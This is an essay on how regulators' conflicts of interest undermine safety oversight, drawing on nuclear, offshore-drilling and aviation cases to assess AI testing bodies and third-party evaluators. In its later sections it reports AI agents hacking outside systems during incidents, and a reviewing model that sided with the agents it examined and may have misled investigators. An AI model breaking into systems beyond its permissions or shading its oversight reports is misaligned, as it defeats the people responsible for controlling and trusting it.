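In 1954, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the SL-1 reactor, responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the safety work. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC had to regulate without requirements so heavy that they would hold the industry back.

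In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with this design than with water-cooled reactors. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the Atomic Energy Commission there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard". The committee also doubted that the group could answer its questions on the planned schedule.

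According to the account by the NRC, the AEC's successor, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted to show Congress that private industry was making progress. In June he said he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The day after Strauss spoke, another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisers' conclusion. The AEC offered their report to its supervising committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray opposed. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

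The majority reasonably argued that the permit was conditional, so the company could build the reactor but not run it until it had answered the safety questions. The AEC's own staff supported this argument. But refusing a licence becomes much harder once a company has spent its money and built the reactor. The reactor got its licence, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt.

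The NRC's historians attribute the AEC's decisions to the kind of evidence it had, not to neglect of safety. Officials could see whether anyone was building reactors, but safety was a matter of judgement, so they found it easier to assume that the safety questions would be answered than that the reactors would be built.

After the dispute, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress made smaller reforms in 1957. It gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made the committee's reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every application. The AEC disliked all three reforms but accepted them because their sponsor had attached them to a bill it badly wanted. The bill provided $500 million of government insurance per reactor, on top of the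 $60 million that private insurers would offer.

The AEC's roles as promoter and overseer conflicted again in the early 1970s. In small-scale experiments, about 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water escaped through a simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The experiments may not have represented a real reactor well. But the AEC wanted to settle the matter without a public debate that could slow orders for new plants, so it quickly issued interim rules. An agency with no stake in those orders could have defended the same rules more convincingly.

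President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The NRC and a separate energy research agency began work on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Safety was only one reason for the split. A U.S. Senate committee report on the bill gave two aims: to bring scattered energy research together and to strengthen nuclear regulation.

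The NRC (2014) credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight", though it is assessing its own creation. Most of its first staff had come from the AEC. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

### The US Minerals Management Service

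The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982 within the Department of the Interior, had a more direct financial conflict of interest. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and regulated drilling safety. The leases and royalties brought the government billions of dollars a year. A presidential commission later found that in some MMS offices, staff evaluations and bonuses depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or approving development.

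On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The crew had been preparing to leave the well until production started. Four days before the explosion, BP had asked the MMS for permission to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well, which meant replacing a long column of heavy drilling mud with much lighter seawater. The MMS approved it in less than 90 minutes. Its rules neither required the pressure test that the crew later misread nor explained how to do one.

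The presidential commission put much of this down to a lack of resources and training. The MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and its budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as drilling moved into much deeper water. A longer review would have helped only if the reviewer had known what to ask. The influence of the agency's role as promoter is easier to see in its slow decision on safety management systems. In 1991 it began considering a rule that would require companies to run a formal system. The industry preferred a voluntary scheme, and the system was still voluntary when the well blew out 19 years later.

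Britain had already dealt with this conflict in 1991, when the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire had recommended the change.

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split into three parts, for leasing, safety and revenue collection. The safety system became compulsory that October, and the leasing and safety bureaus separated a year later. Both bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary. The presidential commission had wanted a more independent safety agency whose head served a fixed term, but Congress did not create one. No comparable blowout occurred in American waters in the next decade, but such blowouts are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of whether the reform worked.

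### Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The agency sometimes helped promote it. In 2007, according to the utility Chubu Electric, NISA asked the company to bring people to a public meeting about its plant and have them ask prepared questions.

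On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and knocked out its electricity, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 a parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). It reported that regulators had told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked the operators to write the justification.

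TEPCO was also slow to check the station against earthquake guidelines that regulators revised in 2006. The check was due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to postpone it to January 2016. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the ground was 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO regarded the figure as a trial calculation and gave it to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. A more independent agency might not have obtained the figure any earlier, but it would have had fewer reasons to tolerate the delayed check.

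In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the consent of parliament, and the law restricts the return of its staff to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority issued stricter standards in 2013, and no reactor ran in Japan from September 2013 until August 2015. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor under the new standards for the first time, at Tsuruga, because an active fault might lie beneath it.

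The economic ministry has since regained some control over reactor regulation. In 2023 the government moved the limit on how long a reactor may operate from the law the authority administers to one the ministry administers. The authority's commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified it.

### The cost in expertise and speed

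The concern about recruitment that congressional staff raised in 1957 applies strongly to AI, because most people who understand the newest models well have worked for the companies that make them. But putting the regulator with the promoter does not guarantee expertise. NISA belonged to a large ministry with close ties to the industry, but the parliamentary inquiry found that its staff lacked technical knowledge, partly because officials kept moving to other posts. The NRC, which was separate from the promoter, went on to build a staff of nearly 3,000.

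A separate agency has the opposite bias from a promoter. If officials are blamed for accidents but not for delay, they might treat the $100 million cost of a year's tests as $10 million, and order the tests for an improvement of 0.1 percentage points. Excessive caution can do harm. After Fukushima, Japan burned more imported fuel while its reactors stood idle. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices caused more deaths, from cold, than the accident did. The new authority was only partly responsible, since many reactors had closed before it existed and local opposition kept some shut.

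Overseers who depend on politicians are not always quick or predictable either. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant De Mooy describes two American interventions in summer 2026. The government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most capable models for 19 days, and OpenAI had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy objects that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify an extension or what happened when time ran out. She proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Such a rule would deal with much of the complaint about speed without giving the promoter control of the review.

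### How the 2025 order weakened the NRC's independence

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC, one of several orders meant to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations, reconsider its radiation limits and cut staff. It also cut back the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC had kept from the governor of Michigan. It reduced the committee to the minimum that the law requires and limited its licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

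The White House argued that the NRC had stifled the industry. According to the order, 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were later completed, but only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation. These figures do not establish how much the NRC was to blame, because demand for electricity slowed, construction costs soared and natural gas became cheap over the same period. Congress had raised a similar concern in 2024, when it told the NRC, with support from both parties, to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power.

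In June 2025 the president dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, years before his term ended. Hanson said he was given no cause. During a later lapse in government funding, the NRC announced that the activities it would continue included critical health and safety functions and work under the executive order.

The 1974 Act still keeps the NRC legally separate from the Department of Energy. But the White House could influence the NRC's decisions by changing the agency's deadlines, advisers, staff and leadership. Anyone judging an overseer's independence therefore has to consider who holds these powers as well as which department the overseer belongs to.

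### Four tests of independence

The cases point to four powers that matter most.

**Appointment and dismissal.** Japan's new authority needs parliament's consent for its commissioners, while the head of the American offshore safety bureau has no fixed term. Hanson's dismissal shows that even a fixed term protects a regulator only if someone will enforce it. One way to check a regulator's independence is to ask whether its head could be dismissed for an unwelcome finding.

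An agency's oversight can suffer if its income rises with the industry's or if it is underfunded. The Minerals Management Service had both problems. Industry fees need not compromise an agency if the legislature sets the total and the agency collects the same amount whatever it decides, which is roughly how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission works.

The AEC's advisers gave a clear warning in 1956, but the commissioners were able to keep it from the public until Murray spoke up. After 1957 the law made such reports public, so a commission that wanted to overrule its advisers had to do so openly. This modest reform required no new agency and would be one of the easiest to copy for AI.

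NISA could order inspections, but it waited years for TEPCO's own check and received the tsunami estimate too late. An overseer needs the legal power to demand documents, access to systems and staff interviews, with penalties for refusal, and it should set its own schedule.

An overseer of AI tests needs independence as well as access. The AEC, the MMS and NISA could all refuse permission to operate, a much stronger power than any AI overseer has over tests, yet promotion still influenced their decisions. A fully independent body without access could report little beyond what developers chose to tell it.

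### The American testing centre in 2026

The US centre that tests AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

CAISSI's mission combines testing with promotion. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the industry's main point of contact in government and evaluates models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty may make the centre reluctant to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use against an American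 company.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director four days after he started, and attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, which is that Burns was still being hired when it chose Chris Fall instead. On either account, officials could drop him without giving a public reason related to his work.

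Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the post had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The head of NIST became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

On 2 June the president signed an order that set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The centre continued testing internally.

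Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for publication to resume. In a letter released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Classifying some results makes sense, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. But officials could withhold those details and still publish which models the centre had tested and what it had concluded.

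The halt was only partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. That month the centre also published a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked the Commerce Secretary to explain the leadership changes and the blocked reports.

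In July the centre could still publish unflattering findings about foreign competitors. In 2024, under its first name, it had also published joint reports with the British on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is the pattern one would expect if promotional aims determined what was published. But two reports are a small sample, and secrecy about the newest American models could also have a genuine security purpose.

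According to CNA, the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. By November, officials had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which cites two former government officials speaking anonymously.

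### Whether closeness brings influence

Supporters of the move say that a testing centre close to the president will get more attention, and perhaps more money. They can point to Transformer's report that the centre, when it was further away, seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models just days before the government took them offline in the summer, but that its results had little effect. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders competed to decide the outcome. Nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, so its independence was achieving little. A White House official also said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

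British experience supports part of this argument. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in Transformer's view the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

But an office can gain influence over decisions while losing control of its findings. Critics quoted by AP fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's results to suit the industry. The move also put the centre under Cairncross, one of the officials who had told it to stop publishing. The centre's budget had not grown by November.

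The two aims are compatible if advice and publication follow different rules. The centre's staff could brief the president on a model before its release, and the law could still require a public summary by a fixed date. De Mooy suggests that the new classified process should at least produce yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Reviewers who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. The National Transportation Safety Board is a precedent for influence through publication. It investigates crashes but cannot order an airline to change anything, so its power rests largely on its published findings. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation around the time it abolished the AEC.

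The developers have defended the centre too. OpenAI asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and Hindustan Times reports that the company talked with officials about preserving the centre's power. This support is weak evidence of the centre's quality, because a developer may prefer a skilled tester it can turn away over a security agency that might delay its products.

### The three AI bodies compared

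The table applies the four tests to the American centre, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Test | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head | Commerce Department, under White House influence; no fixed term | The science and technology ministry | The European Commission |
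| Who sets the budget | Congress: $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Ministers: about £66 million a year | The Commission, within a budget that the European Parliament and member states approve |
| Who can block publication | White House officials, as in June 2026 | The ministry; staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements | The Commission; the law also protects trade secrets |
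| Can it compel access | No | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026, with fines for refusal |

The British institute's advantage is mainly money and skill. According to Mint, it has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Transformer reports that developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that the American centre found. But the British institute's ministry also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and the institute still depends on developers' goodwill for access.

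The AI Office passes the access test, but it shares the AEC's weakness of both overseeing and promoting a technology. The Commission set it up in 2024 to enforce the rules and to support the development and use of AI in Europe, and put the units responsible for both tasks under one director. The three bodies that were broken up also had legal powers, so the AI Office's first decisions against a European company will be better evidence of its independence than its powers on paper.

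The US government could shut down Anthropic's models with an export-control order, but De Mooy notes that it cannot legally force a company to hand over a model for testing unless it uses emergency production powers. Companies cooperate because refusing may leave them worse off. Under the accord they signed in September, a board that the companies set up themselves will judge whether they keep their promises. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the board is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

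Members of Congress have drafted several remedies. Transformer describes one bill that would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST, but keep it in the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. A statute would do more for the centre's independence if it also gave the director a fixed term, set publication dates and created a power to demand access.

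Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the Department of State or the Department of War. The Department of Energy has the scientists and the secure computers, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and descends from the AEC's promotional half. The Department of War would be a major customer for the models. Moving the centre to either of these two departments would get it away from the Commerce Department but give it a new conflict of interest.

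## Choosing and paying the inspectors

Even an independent overseer rarely has enough staff to check everything, so it relies on inspectors who work for somebody else. Whoever chooses and pays those inspectors can influence what they report. In American aviation, the company under inspection has chosen and paid its own inspectors.

### Boeing's staff as the regulator's inspectors

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had approved the aircraft in March 2017.

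*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed description of the approval. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That objection is stronger for the staff's judgments, such as "regulatory capture", than for their account of events, which is based largely on documents from Boeing and the FAA.

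The FAA delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose some of its own employees as "authorized representatives" to check designs on the FAA's behalf. They reported to Boeing managers, whereas under an older system the FAA had appointed such engineers itself and dealt with them directly. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised the programme's roughly 1,500 Boeing employees.

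The FAA delegated more as the project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, it first handed over 28 of the 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. By late 2016 it had handed over 79 of 91.

There are good arguments for delegating certification work to manufacturers. Their engineers know the design best, and in March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. U.S. airlines also had no passenger deaths in accidents from February 2009 to April 2018, while manufacturers' staff did much of the certification.

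### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose. MCAS countered this by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, it worked only at high speed and only when the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were both extreme. It could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time.

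Flight tests then showed a similar problem at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of the wing, but a false reading from one was now enough to trigger MCAS. MCAS could also act again seconds after the pilots had corrected it, and two activations could take the stabiliser close to its limit. The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still described the weaker version.

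Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", which helped justify using a single sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. According to the House Transportation Committee, several authorized representatives knew about this test and none told the FAA.

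Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing staff decided to describe it outside the company as part of an older system, and an authorized representative agreed.

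### The pilots' manual and the warning light

On 30 March 2016, the day Boeing managers approved a stronger version of the MCAS flight-control software, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed knew only about the weaker version, and the technical pilot may not have known about the change either. That November, after MCAS surprised him in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Two months later, he still reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from the training material. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

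Airlines received their first description of MCAS from Boeing on 10 November 2018, 12 days after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing was even slower to report a fault in the "AOA Disagree" alert, which tells pilots when the two wing-angle sensors give different readings. The alert was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only if the airline had also bought an optional display. According to Business Jet Traveler, it did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, three months after the first delivery, but planned to fix it in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft. It told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash, about 15 months after finding the error.

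Boeing maintained that pilots did not need the alert to fly safely. Indonesian investigators thought it would have helped mechanics on the ground. One of the sensors on the Lion Air aircraft had been reading about 21 degrees too high on the previous flight. Without the alert, the crew could not report that the sensors disagreed, and the mechanics missed a clue to the cause.

The FAA was also slow to respond. According to the House Transportation Committee, an FAA analysis after the first crash estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed.

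### Pressure on the representatives, and the 2020 Act

In 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and 39 per cent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, while 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show how often pressure changed a technical finding, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. But it suggests why representatives who knew about the slow simulator response or the broken alert might have kept quiet. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors that the committee's staff identified, alongside production pressure and a culture of concealment.

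Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed several parts of the system:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act for it, and must assign them an FAA safety adviser.
- Managers may not interfere with these employees, who may talk to the FAA directly.
- The FAA may not delegate decisions about a new or unusual critical design feature until it has examined the manufacturer's assumptions, including how quickly pilots will react.
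- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS, or face fines.

The manufacturer still pays the representatives. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against representatives, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

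### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The Boeing inquiries cannot show how the same inspectors would have behaved if somebody else had paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested almost exactly this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years.

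Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants and auditors both said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it barely read them.

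The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced return visits to repeat a random sample of readings. Each had a 20 per cent chance of a check.
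- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the checks showed them to be.

Towards the end of the second year, the agency also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a pollutant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system the figure was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6 per cent.

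Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants that had polluted most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest audit. Plants might have cut pollution much less if the regulator had been unable to punish them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement. Boeing's authorized representatives might also have reported more to the FAA under different terms, though aircraft certification involves far more judgement than measuring smoke or waste water.

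Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed, though a separate, non-randomised comparison suggested that paying for accuracy had its own effect. They also cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

The unannounced checks cost little relative to their deterrent effect. If an auditor falsifies 10 readings and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of a check, the agency has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of re-measuring at least one.

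### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Donations fund METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It does not charge developers for its assessments, so it avoids the most direct conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits. But developers do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

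In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its findings.

OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions on 29 July, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the evaluators saw dated from 7 July or later. The review period left out related behaviour during training since May, and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded three subjects an overseer would particularly want to know about: whether the safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone, and whether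 OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but OpenAI chose those advisers too.

The three evaluators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for this and said it greatly strengthened the report. The final findings depended on those extra visits, which OpenAI was not obliged to offer.

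OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the outline of the terms. It let the evaluators publish 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The evaluators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they said it had not. The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* went too far in arguing that the power to redact meant the inquiry wasn't independent at all. The restrictions on scope probably mattered more than the redactions, because a disclosure about redactions doesn't cover questions the evaluators weren't allowed to ask.

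The evaluators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have reduced this risk of common-cause failure, although OpenAI might have objected to sharing its transcripts with a competitor.

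The need for access can create some of the same pressure on inspectors as a fee. The evaluators wrote that METR relies on strong working relationships with developers, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected their drafting and redaction choices, though they stood by their conclusions. METR's refusal to take payment cannot remove this conflict.

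### The wider terms at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed that METR would investigate four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The first agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

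Before the inquiry began, preparing for it led Anthropic to find a fourth incident. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three. It found the fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR, because the first search had missed a whole set of transcripts. The Gujarat plants similarly cut their pollution when they expected an honest audit.

The eight weeks would have ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December. On 5 November it did publish two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that work as separate from the incident inquiry.

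In October, AI companies and evaluators were still negotiating who would control the publication of findings. Two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

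On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

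Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Caution with a new partner is reasonable, but Anthropic will decide whether to promote SecureBio after seeing its review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's approval to get more access arguably does depend on it operationally.

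METR's record gives some reason for optimism. In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR was willing to say that a result might be over a threshold, whereas paid auditors in Gujarat tended to report results just inside the limit. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and a smaller one might find it harder to risk losing access.

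Readers had to take much of the November research on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what was speeding up the research would give competitors a roadmap and make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument justifies keeping the evidence from the public, but not from an overseer with a legal duty to protect it.

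The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who can limit what comes out | Who checks the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | A small FAA office |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring someone else | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Nobody | An independent agency, at random |
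| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI, through scope and redactions | Nobody outside |
| METR at Anthropic since October | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, through narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Nobody outside |

METR's terms remove the payment problem and, at Anthropic, much of the editorial problem. In both cases the developer still chose its inspector, and no independent body repeated any of the work.

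### Proposals for auditing AI developers

The White House accord that AI companies signed in September commits them to outside evaluation but does not specify how it should work, according to Reuters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) gives a much more detailed plan, with four AI Assurance Levels that rise as the auditor relies less on the company's word.

| Level | What it involves | Recommendation |
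|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Baseline for all developers of the most capable models |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible; needs research and trials |
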